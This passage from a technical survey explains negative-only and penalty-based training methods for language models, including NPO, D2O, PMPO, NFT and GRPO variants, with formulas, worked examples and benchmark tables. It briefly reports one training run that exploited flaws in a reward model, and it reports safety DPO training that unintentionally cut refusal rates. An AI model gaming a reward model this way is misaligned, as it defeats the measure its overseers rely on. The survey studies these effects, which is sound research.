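At the start Δ is zero and the weight is 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely still has a weight of 0.77. Small changes per token can lower the weight further, because Δ adds up over all the tokens of an answer. If each of 100 tokens becomes 10% less likely, Δ is about −10.5 and the weight falls to 0.52. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

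Zhang and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it in proportion to the logarithm of that number, so the drift slows as training continues.

"Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" tested forgetting on TOFU, a dataset about fictional authors, by comparing the model's outputs with those of a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. It counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When the task was to forget 5% of the fictional authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss, which trains the model to imitate correct answers about the authors it should remember, passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. With a suitably weighted retain loss, NPO also passed at 50%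 and 90%.

The best results come from combining negative preference optimization (NPO) with a retain loss, which rewards right answers, so the training is not negative-only. Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that the retain loss improved forgetting as well as general ability, up to a point. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts.

NPO alone does much worse on some tasks. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports results for MUSE-News, a benchmark built on news articles. The original model scored 55.2 on knowledge it was supposed to keep. Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain loss both reduced that score to 0. NPO with a retain loss reduced it only to 40.5, but the model then scored 54.6 on the knowledge it was supposed to lose, compared with 63.9 before unlearning and 33.1 for a model trained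 without that material.

The fading weight is not enough because NPO uses the reference model only to set the size of the penalty on the listed answer. The loss has no term that keeps the other answers at their original probabilities, so the most likely alternative can still take most of the probability removed from the listed answer. For this reason, Xu and colleagues add a further safeguard when they apply the same loss to fresh rollouts.

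### Distributional Dispreference Optimization

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, wanted to make a model less harmful using only answers that people had marked as bad. They argue that the "good" answers in safety datasets are unreliable, since many are harmful themselves or barely better than the bad ones. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), replaces the chosen answer in DPO with several answers from the model itself. In their main experiments, where every reference model was the original one, the loss was

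−log σ( (β/K) Σ log [π(yᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ)] − α log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

where y⁻ is the bad answer, y₁ to y_K are the model's own answers to the same prompt, and α and β set the strength of the two parts. They used 11 self-generated answers per prompt and set both α and β to 0.1.

The self-generated answers act as an anchor. Without them, the loss is the same as NPO's up to a constant factor, so the ablation also compares the two methods. The experiment trained Alpaca-7B and used a separate reward model to score harmfulness, where lower is better. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

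| Training | Harmfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.36 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | 20 |
| D2O without self-generated answers | −0.91 | 34 |
| D2O without special instructions | 1.09 | 22 |
| DPO on the same data as D2O | −2.97 | 52 |
| D2O | −4.27 | 62 |

Duan and colleagues call the gradient-ascent result catastrophic unlearning, but that model scored the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as it did before training, so it seems to have barely changed.

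The row without special instructions matters more for negative-only training. The researchers gave the model various instructions, including moral ones, when generating the anchor answers. When they left these out, D2O reduced harmfulness less than with no anchor at all. Much of the benefit therefore came from anchor answers that were better than the model's usual ones. D2O's human labels covered only bad answers, but its updates also raised the probability of answers that the instructions had improved.

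### Removing wrong answers and renormalising the rest

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, start from a description of the ideal result. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called PMPO. The ideal model q gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by the chance that it is right, then rescales so that the total is one:

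q(y) = π₀(y) × P(right | y) / Z

Z is the total probability that the reference model gives to right answers. If every answer is either right or wrong, q is the reference model with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities divided by Z. For example, if the reference probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only A is marked wrong, q gives them probabilities of 0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

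B remains three times as likely as C. D's probability also doubles, because nobody has marked it wrong yet. If a later check rejects D, removing it leaves B with probability 0.75 and C with 0.25.

To bring the trained model π close to q, PMPO maximises Σ q(y) log π(y). The usual way is to sample right answers and imitate them. Abdolmaleki and colleagues instead replace P(right | y) with 1 − P(wrong | y), which splits the sum in two:

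(1/Z) [ Σ π₀(y) log π(y) − Σ π₀(y) P(wrong | y) log π(y) ]

The first sum rewards imitation of the reference model. Apart from a constant, it equals −KL(π₀ ‖ π), where

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

The second sum is the average log-probability of wrong answers, multiplied by W, the total probability that the reference model gives them. Multiplying the whole expression by Z/W does not change which π is best for a given prompt, and it leaves this quantity to maximise:

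−(average of log π(y) over wrong answers) − (1/W) KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The ideal of removing the wrong answers and renormalising therefore leads to gradient ascent on those answers plus a KL penalty, and the derivation also gives the penalty's strength. In the example, W is 0.5, so the strength is 2. At that value, the KL term's pull towards A exactly cancels the unlimited push against it, leaving only imitation of the reference model on B, C and D.

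In practice PMPO uses one strength, β, for every prompt. (This β is unrelated to the one in NPO.) For the example, we can calculate where many small gradient steps would eventually lead if each logit could move independently:

| β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1.25 or less | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

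If β is too high, the model still assigns some probability to the wrong answer. Setting it too low concentrates probability on B, and when β is 1.25 or below, B ends up with all of it, as it would under gradient ascent.

The right β for a prompt depends on how often the reference model answers it wrong. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, β should be 10, and if it is wrong 90% of the time, β should be about 1.1. A single β is therefore too low for easy prompts, where there are many right answers to protect, and too high for hard ones.

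The direction of the KL term also matters. PMPO averages over the reference model's outputs, so the penalty becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that the reference model gives. Many RLVR methods average over the current model's outputs instead. The KL term is then only log 2, about 0.69, when A is removed completely, so no value of β could limit the push against a listed answer.

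### Experiments with PMPO

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tested PMPO on standard mathematical functions, where the policy had to find the input with the best value. With a KL penalty, training on the worse two of every four samples was enough. They then tested it on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure stand, walk and run. At each step the policy proposed four actions, and a learned value function marked the best two as accepted and the worst two as rejected. They tried values from 0 to 2 for β, the weight on the KL penalty. Training on the rejected actions alone worked well only when β was above 1, and could collapse quickly when the penalty was too weak. Training on the accepted actions alone worked about equally well at every value. Since half of the actions were rejected, the derivation suggests a β of about 2, which was also their default for training on rejections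 alone.

The language experiment used Gemma 2B, a small open model, and 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. Training on the bottom two alone again raised the reward if β was high enough. Training on all four answers raised it faster, but that version was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model, and its win rate against the original Gemma fell partway through training.

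The "rejected" answers in these runs were the worst two out of four, so a rejected answer could still be good. The answers were also newly generated during training, and the researchers regularly updated the reference model. The runs show that a KL penalty can stabilise training on rejected answers, but they do not test a fixed list.

In the robot-stacking experiment, a robot arm had to stack objects using camera images. The researchers had 140,000 recorded episodes, many of them bad. They trained a value function on all the episodes and used it to accept or reject individual steps in the first 40,000 episodes. They had recordings from the reference policy but not its exact probabilities, so they replaced the KL penalty with imitation of all 140,000 episodes.

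| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
| Accepted steps | 27 |
| Accepted steps and imitation | 26 |
| Rejected steps and imitation | 77 |
| Accepted steps, rejected steps and imitation | 93 |

Adding rejections to imitation more than tripled the reward, while adding accepted steps made almost no difference. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make this effect strong, with few good examples among the labelled episodes, and that it may be weaker in more natural settings. Accepted steps did help when rejections were also used, raising the reward from 77 to 93.

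### Whether a KL penalty is a positive target in disguise

On a strict reading of the definition of negative-only training, the KL penalty's upward push on right answers rules PMPO out.

However, the KL term's push carries no information about which answers are right. In the example, it restores C and D in proportion to their reference probabilities, whichever of them is right, whereas a reward for C would depend on how C was marked. The KL penalty does have a positive target, but that target is the model's earlier behaviour, and the wrong answers are the only source of new information about correctness. One can reasonably call such a method negative-only as long as one states that it uses a reference model.

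The stacking results fit this view. Imitation alone scored 24, so the target was a poor policy, and adding the rejections raised the score to 77.

This conclusion depends on what the reference contains. An earlier copy of the same model adds no judgement about right and wrong, but D2O's anchor answers and a retain loss on correct answers do, because someone wrote the instructions that improved the samples in the first case and chose the correct answers in the second. In the stacking experiment, filtering the recordings before imitating them would also add such judgement.

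The reference model also limits how much removing wrong answers can help. If a right answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the reference model, removing wrong answers with a total probability of 0.5 raises it to only 0.0002.

### What later methods changed

One group of successors to NPO changes the weight. NPO assigns a single weight to a whole answer, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) points out that this weight can vary with the answer's length and its reference probability. For example, if every token of an answer becomes 10% less likely and β is 0.1, a 10-token answer still has a weight of 0.95, while a 1,000-token answer has a weight of about 0.00005. The long answer is then barely penalized, although each of its tokens is almost as likely as before.

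Li and colleagues describe weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's penalty by π_y^α, where π_y is the token's probability and α is a setting. With α at 1, a token with probability 0.01 gets a hundredth of the full penalty. Zhu and colleagues' analysis of on-policy training contains the same factor of π_y, which is unnecessary there but useful on a fixed list, where rare answers come up as often as likely ones. Unlike unlikelihood training, weighted gradient ascent also has almost no effect on tokens with probabilities near one.

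Another approach, smoothed gradient ascent, mixes the penalty with ordinary training on normal text. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* lists seven settings of the method on MUSE-News, and all of them scored 0 on the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

Li and colleagues address the squeezing effect. They asked a model trained with NPO which language an invented author writes in. Before unlearning, the model had answered that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. Afterwards it answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original wording had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still gave the same fact. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the probability removed from the original answer goes to other likely answers, and the most likely of these are often paraphrases.

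Their method therefore penalises the model's own most confident outputs along with the listed answer. One version spreads the penalty over the most likely tokens at each position, and the other samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the list. On three unlearning benchmarks, both versions balanced forgetting and retained ability better than earlier methods.

This suits unlearning, where the developer probably wants to remove any confident answer about the subject. On a mathematics problem, the most confident alternative may be correct, so penalising it automatically would be a mistake. A verifier could first filter out the correct samples, and penalising only the remaining wrong ones amounts to on-policy negative-only training.

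## Group-relative updates when only failures are penalised

GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compares the rollouts for each prompt as a group. A group in which every rollout fails produces no update, which complicates removing the rewards for success.

### The advantage and the clipped loss

GRPO samples G rollouts for a prompt, and a verifier gives them marks r₁ to r_G. The advantage of rollout i is

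A_i = (r_i − mean of the marks) / (standard deviation of the marks)

and every token in the rollout gets this same advantage. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. GRPO maximises this quantity, averaged over tokens and rollouts:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint, and ε is often 0.2. The original version also subtracts a KL penalty, which many later users leave out.

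For a failed rollout with an advantage of −1, the formula works out as follows:

| ρ | ρA | Clipped version | Minimum | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | continues |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | continues |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | continues |
| 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | stops |

At a ratio of 0.7, the minimum is the clipped value of −0.8, which doesn't change with the token's probability, so the gradient is zero. Nothing limits the penalty as the ratio rises. If other updates have made a failed token 50% more likely since sampling, its penalty is 1.5 times as strong as it was at the start.

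Clipping only loosely limits how far a token's probability can fall. The gradient disappears only after the ratio has dropped below 0.8, so one large step can go well past that limit. The comparison also resets with each new batch, so a token that keeps appearing in failed answers can lose another 20% each time. Ten such rounds would leave it with 11% of its original probability. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

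### The size of the penalty

If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and a share p of the group passes, the mean score is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Each failure then has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)), and each pass has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). This table gives the values for groups of eight, along with the totals that a fixed penalty of −1 per failure would produce.

| Successes | Advantage of each failure | Total over all failures | Total at −1 per failure |
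|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| 1 | −0.38 | −2.65 | −7 |
| 2 | −0.58 | −3.46 | −6 |
| 3 | −0.77 | −3.87 | −5 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −4.00 | −4 |
| 5 | −1.29 | −3.87 | −3 |
| 6 | −1.73 | −3.46 | −2 |
| 7 | −2.65 | −2.65 | −1 |

The penalty grows as failures become rarer because GRPO measures each failure against the group's average. In a group of eight, with successes scored 1 and failures 0, the average is 0.125 with one success and 0.875 with seven, so a failure is seven times as far below average in the second case. The standard deviation is 0.33 in both cases, so the normalised penalty is also seven times as large. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the penalty on a single failure equals the combined advantages of the seven successes.

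Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. A failure's advantage is then −p, the same group weight that Xu and colleagues use in their negative-only method for one-sided checks. This advantage is still zero when nothing passes.

### Two ways to keep only the failures

If a trainer discards the successes before computing advantages, every remaining rollout has a reward of 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. Negative-only training therefore has to change the procedure in one of two ways.

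A method that penalises only failures can drop the normalisation and give every failure a raw penalty of −1, as Zhu and colleagues do in NSR, or it can compute the advantages with the successes included and then discard the successes' updates, which leaves a group-relative penalty on each failure. A related method in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) keeps both kinds of update but has separate settings for each.

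The two penalties differ most when every attempt in a group fails. Raw penalties are largest for those groups, totalling −8 in the table, while group-relative penalties are zero.

Group-relative penalties also emphasise different prompts from raw penalties. The expected update from raw penalties is the gradient of the success rate p. With large groups, group-relative penalties multiply that gradient by √(p/(1 − p)), which is 1/3 for a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time and 3 for one that it solves 90% of the time. Training then concentrates on prompts that the model can mostly solve already. Ordinary GRPO doesn't have this bias because it also updates on successes, for which the multiplier is 3 at 10% and 1/3 at 90%, so the total is about 3.3 at both rates.

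Unlike raw penalties, group-relative penalties depend on how many rollouts passed, so they use information about the successes, as Xu and colleagues' method does.

### Working out the right answers from the wrong ones

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning*, arrived at the group-relative penalty without starting from rewards. Their method, Negative-aware Fine-Tuning (NFT), treats the current policy π as a mixture of a policy π⁺ that gives only right answers and a policy π⁻ that gives only wrong ones:

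π = p × π⁺ + (1 − p) × π⁻

In the four-answer example, A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and B and C are right, so p is 0.4. The right-answer policy π⁺ gives B 0.75 and C 0.25, and the wrong-answer policy π⁻ gives A 0.83 and D 0.17. Anyone who knows π, p and π⁻ can solve for π⁺, which for B is (0.3 − 0.6 × 0)/0.4 = 0.75.

NFT applies the same rearrangement during training. Let π_θ be the model in training, which should end up as π⁺. The corresponding wrong-answer policy is

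(π − p × π_θ) / (1 − p)

NFT adjusts π_θ to maximise the probability that this expression gives to the sampled wrong answers, which makes those answers less likely under π_θ itself. Chen, Zheng and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this procedure produces exactly π⁺, even if it trains on wrong answers alone. PMPO aims for the same distribution, in which the wrong answers are removed and the probabilities of the rest are rescaled.

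For one wrong answer the loss is

−log[ (1 − pρ) / (1 − p) ]

At the first update, when ρ is 1, its gradient gives the answer a weight of −p/(1 − p). This weight is −7 in a group with seven successes out of eight, and −0.14 in a group with one success. NFT then multiplies the weights for each prompt by √((1 − p)/p) to emphasise hard prompts. The results, −2.65 and −0.38, equal GRPO's advantages. The full method also trains on right answers with a weight of 1, and the same multiplier turns that into GRPO's advantage for a success. NFT and GRPO are therefore identical when training is strictly on-policy, with one update per batch.

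GRPO and NFT differ once a batch supplies several updates. GRPO applies its full penalty until the ratio falls to 0.8, then applies none. NFT's penalty weakens as the ratio falls. If half of the group passed, it drops to 83% of its initial strength at a ratio of 0.8 and 67% at 0.5. In tests on Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the full NFT method matched or outperformed GRPO.

The mixture also explains why the penalty disappears when p is zero. The current policy then produces only wrong answers, and sampling more of them gives no information about the right ones. NFT skips these prompts, but it estimates p from a few rollouts, so it also skips some prompts that the model can occasionally solve.

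### When every attempt fails

Groups in which every rollout fails can make up a large share of training. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using 16 rollouts per prompt. Nearly 45% of groups contained no correct answer early in training, and about 35% contained none at the end.

Skipping groups in which every attempt fails removes a larger share of the expected improvement in negative-only training than in ordinary RLVR. Suppose the model solves a prompt 5% of the time and each group has eight attempts. Under raw penalties, the all-failure groups provide about 70% of the expected improvement on that prompt, compared with 35% if successes also receive +1.

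However, the useful signal in these groups is weak, because a single failure carries little information when the model usually fails. The rest of each penalty is noise, which cancels out only over many samples. If the model can never solve a prompt, the penalties average to zero and are entirely noise.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that this noise can outweigh the signal. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems using REINFORCE, with rewards of +1 and −1 and four rollouts per prompt, and tested the effect of removing different groups. Removing groups in which every answer was wrong increased training reward the most. Removing groups in which every answer was right helped little, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing once both kinds of group were removed. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage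 over plain REINFORCE is that it ignores prompts on which every attempt fails.

They then compared the methods on three mathematics benchmarks. Reinforce-Rej is REINFORCE without the all-failed and all-correct groups.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, average accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.1 | 23.6 |
| REINFORCE | 24.2 | 53.9 |
| GRPO | 28.4 | 56.3 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 28.5 | 56.4 |

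One of their results fits this explanation badly. Subtracting the group's mean reward also sets every advantage in an all-failed group to zero, so it should have helped about as much as removing those groups. But it did not raise the reward, and the model moved further from its starting point.

### Adding an imagined success

Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, wanted to learn from all-failed groups without using the full raw penalty. Their method adds one imaginary rollout with the maximum reward to each group before computing the mean and standard deviation. The model never trains on this rollout, which has no text. With c successes among G real rollouts, each failure's advantage becomes

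−√( (c + 1) / (G − c) )

NGRPO uses GRPO's usual formula but estimates the success rate as (c + 1)/(G + 1), where c is the number of successes in G attempts. When all eight attempts fail, the estimate is one in nine, and each failure gets −0.35. With one success, each failure gets −0.53 instead of GRPO's −0.38, and with seven, −2.83 instead of −2.65. Real successes earn smaller rewards than under GRPO. To keep training stable, NGRPO also stops penalising a token once its probability has fallen by 16% and stops rewarding one once its probability has risen by 24%.

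Nan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset and summarised pass@k, for k from 1 to 256, as the area under its curve. The ablation separates the effect of the all-failed groups from the other changes:

| Version | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.33 | 81.04 |
| Imagined success and new clipping, without all-failed groups | 30.54 | 84.37 |
| The same, with all-failed groups | 31.28 | 86.09 |

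The all-failed groups accounted for about a quarter of the gain on AIME and a third of the gain on AMC. Most of the improvement came from changing the balance between rewards and penalties in mixed groups. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so NGRPO's rise in pass@256 from 53% to 60% amounts to two more problems.

Adding more imagined successes made the results worse. The AIME score fell from 31.28 with one imagined success to 30.96 with two and 28.85 with four, the last barely above GRPO's score. In an all-failed group of eight, two imagined successes raise the penalty to −0.50 and four raise it to −0.71. This suggests that a small penalty works better than a large one, although the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's size, because the extra imagined successes also change the mixed groups.

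### Larger penalties for confident mistakes

A uniform penalty treats every failure in a group alike. Feng and colleagues' method, LENS, penalises a wrong answer more when the model was confident in it. They start from the task of predicting whether an answer is right. If a question has N right answers and the ideal policy chooses evenly among them, each has probability D = 1/N, so π/D can serve as an estimate of the chance that an answer is right. Fitting this estimate to the verifier's marks by maximum likelihood gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of

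−π / (D − π)

With two right answers, D is 0.5. A wrong answer with probability 0.4 then gets −4, and one with probability 0.05 gets −0.11. With only one right answer, D is 1, and the part of the loss for wrong answers is unlikelihood training applied to whole answers.

Because a long answer has a tiny total probability, the practical version of LENS instead uses the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities. It divides the penalties by the group size and, in all-failed groups, sets D to twice the highest of these means. It then subtracts the group's average and multiplies the result by 0.25.

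Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, four with a mean token probability of 0.9 and four with 0.6. The initial penalties are −0.125 and −0.0625, respectively. Subtracting the average turns them into −0.031 and +0.031, and the last step shrinks them to −0.008 and +0.008. The less confident wrong answers therefore become slightly more likely, and every weight is more than a hundred times smaller than a raw penalty.

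With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LENS raised pass@1 on the MATH benchmark from 54.1 to 56.6 and pass@16 from 72.7 to 75.3, averaged over two runs. Qwen-2.5-3B gained 1.5 and 1.8 points. Feng and colleagues also tested each part of the method on Llama with a different training set. Adjusting only the all-failed groups raised pass@1 from 56.9 to 58.1, adjusting only the mixed groups raised it to 57.4, and doing both raised it to 58.6. The 1.2-point gain from the all-failed groups needs replication, because each version was trained only once and, with 16 rollouts per prompt, no answer in an all-failed group can get a weight larger than about 0.015.

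### Partial credit for wrong answers

A solution can be wrong because of one slip near the end. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, use a second language model as a judge to find the first mistake in each failed solution. Their method, SGPO, appeared in 2025 under the name Spectral Policy Optimization. If s is the share of steps before the first mistake, the reward for a wrong answer is

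1 / (1 + exp(−10(s − 0.5)))

A solution that goes wrong at the first step gets a reward of 0.01. One with two sound steps out of five gets 0.27, and one with three gets 0.73. A right answer gets 1. GRPO then computes advantages as usual.

Suppose that in a group of eight failed solutions, four go wrong immediately, two have two sound steps out of five, and two have three. Their advantages are −0.83, +0.05 and +1.61, respectively. The best two wrong solutions therefore get almost as large an advantage as the 1.73 that each right answer would get if the group had two successes. SGPO is therefore well outside negative-only training. The judge also sees a reference solution, so the training signal draws on a known right answer.

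Chen, Li and colleagues used the judge only on all-failed groups, and only for the first three of twelve passes through the data, so their comparison with GRPO isolates the effect of those groups. Across five models, SGPO raised the average score on nine benchmarks by 0.7 to 2.5 points. The largest gain came from a 7-billion-parameter model with the best of four judges. With two of the other judges, tested over four runs each, that model scored about one point higher than with GRPO. SGPO did worse than GRPO on some individual benchmarks, and Chen, Li and colleagues say it helps less when solutions go wrong early.

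They also ran an offline experiment that used only all-failed groups. They sampled six answers per question from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, kept the questions for which every sampled answer was wrong, and trained on the graded failures. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on right answers alone.

| Training of the 32B model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Training questions |
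|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 17.1 | 83.6 | 45.9 | 34.6 |
| Graded failures only | 69.5 | 20.4 | 83.0 | 46.4 | 36.5 |
| Right answers only | 66.9 | 18.8 | 83.6 | 47.4 | 41.9 |

Training on right answers improved performance most on the training questions, but training on failures did at least as well on two of the four test sets. AMC and AIME are small, with 40 and 30 problems, but the experiment still suggests that a model can learn something useful from failures if a judge can tell better failures from worse ones.

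### Whether the findings conflict

These methods give failures very different weights when all eight attempts fail:

| Method | Weight on each failure | Measured effect of including all-failed groups |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with marks of ±1 | −1 | Lower training reward |
| NGRPO | −0.35 | +0.7 on AIME, +1.7 on AMC (area under pass@k) |
| LENS | between −0.03 and +0.03 | +1.3 points of pass@1 on MATH |
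| SGPO | positive or negative, depending on the judge | +0.7 to +2.5 points across nine benchmarks |
| GRPO and NFT | 0 | – |

Most of the disagreement disappears once we account for how each method weights failures. Xiong and colleagues show that full, uniform penalties on all-failed groups can hurt, and call for more selective ways of using failures. NGRPO reduces the penalty, while LENS and SGPO distinguish among failures. None of these three results implies that adding a raw −1 to every failure would have helped Xiong and colleagues' model.

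*AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed −1 to the group-relative advantage of every failure, so failures in an all-failed group get the full −1. It still outperformed GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raising pass@1 on MATH from 76.2 to 77.2 and pass@256 from 94.7 to 96.6. But AGPO also changes how it rewards successes, and no experiment removes the all-failed groups, so those groups may have contributed nothing to the gain or even reduced it.

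The model's starting ability probably matters too. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 88% of the MATH test problems at least once in eight attempts, so all-failed groups would be fairly rare on similar training problems. Xiong and colleagues' Llama model averaged 13% on their benchmarks, and at that success rate 57% of groups of four would contain no right answer. Removing the all-failed and all-correct groups improved Llama by 4.3 points and Qwen by 2.5, which fits this explanation.

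Differences in model ability cannot explain all of these results, though. Nan and colleagues report that training with −1 for failures and +0.1 for successes can collapse, with a sharp drop in the number of problems the model solves every time. Xu, Yao and colleagues used the same two values with the same model and dataset, but their run finished slightly ahead of GRPO on MATH.

In all the online comparisons, the model also earned rewards for right answers, which could offset some of the noise from all-failed groups. Zhu and colleagues' NSR runs had no such rewards, yet they matched or outperformed GRPO in many cases. So full penalties on all-failed groups don't always ruin training, even without rewards for right answers.

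## Steps that right and wrong answers share

GRPO and most of its variants apply the same weight to every token in a failed answer, including the tokens of correct steps. The credit-assignment problem is working out which parts of an answer caused its success or failure.

Wrong answers often begin with correct steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong solutions from a training run. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and on average the first error came 34% of the way through. In the longer attempts studied in *InT* (2026), more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step.

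Liu and colleagues also tested whether these correct openings are useful. On 8 of 30 competition problems, a model failed all 32 attempts but solved the problem at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. Each problem could get up to 1,024 continuations, compared with only 32 original attempts, so some of the successes may be due to the extra tries.

### A slip at the fourth line

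Suppose a coat costs $80 after a 20% discount, and the question asks for its original price. Two solutions begin with the same three lines:

1. Let p be the original price.
2. The discount leaves 80% of it, so the coat now costs 0.8p.
3. So 0.8p = 80.

The right solution continues with "p = 80 / 0.8 = 100", and the wrong one with "p = 80 × 0.8 = 64". If these two solutions form a group, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. NSR gives them 0 and −1.

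| Line | GRPO, right solution | GRPO, wrong solution | GRPO, total | NSR, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 to 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Right fourth line | +1 | – | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong fourth line | – | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a right and a wrong answer share three correct lines and differ only in the fourth. GRPO trains on both answers, so the reward for the right one cancels the penalty on the shared lines, and only the probabilities of the fourth lines change. Negative sample reinforcement (NSR) trains only on the wrong answer, so it lowers the probability of the three correct lines along with the wrong one.

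In larger groups, one success may not cancel the penalty that failed rollouts put on a shared opening. GRPO in effect sums the advantages of the rollouts that use an opening, so the opening becomes more likely only if its success rate is above the group's average. Suppose four of eight rollouts set up the equation and one of them passes, while three of the other four pass. Half the group passes, so each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages for the equation sum to 1 − 3 = −2, and it becomes less likely even though it is correct. The success rate rises for now because the model does better with other openings, but the model then gets less practice at solving the equation.

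In negative-only training, only failures after other openings can offset the penalty on a sound opening. Suppose the model sets up the equation with probability 0.9 and then succeeds half the time. Otherwise it starts by adding 20% to $80, which always fails. With a step size of 1, each failure after the equation lowers the equation's logit by 0.1, and each failure after the other opening raises it by 0.9. The equation's logit therefore rises by an average of 0.36 per group of eight responses. However, in about 43% of groups, every response starts with the equation, and NSR makes the equation less likely in nearly all of these groups, while GRPO would leave its probability unchanged.

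### Likelihood displacement in preference pairs

In the calculations so far, each logit moves independently. In a real model, penalising one answer can also lower the probability of a similar right answer, even if the two share no tokens. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied this in DPO, which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. They use the term likelihood displacement when the chosen answer's probability falls even as the training loss improves.

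A model computes a token's logit as the dot product of the token's own vector and the hidden state, a vector that summarises the text so far. Moving the hidden state can therefore change every logit at once. Suppose the token vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is (0, −1). A step of exactly (0, −1) leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1.

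A penalty on "Never" alone moves the hidden state away from that token's vector and towards the probability-weighted average of the token vectors. The direction of this move is (−0.2, −1), which also lowers "No".

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After preferring "No" to "Never" | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| After only penalising "Never" | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

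These vectors were chosen to make the effect easy to see, but Razin and colleagues also observed it in real models. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

DPO training meant to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often made them refuse less often. Each model generated two answers to every prompt, and refusals were ranked above compliance. For over 70% of prompts both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose the better one and DPO penalised the other. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops were similar on test prompts.

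Razin and colleagues traced the problem to pairs whose answers have similar hidden states. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states over the chosen answer and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. Their score for a pair is

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. This also worked better than keeping all the pairs and adding a term that rewards imitation of the chosen answers.

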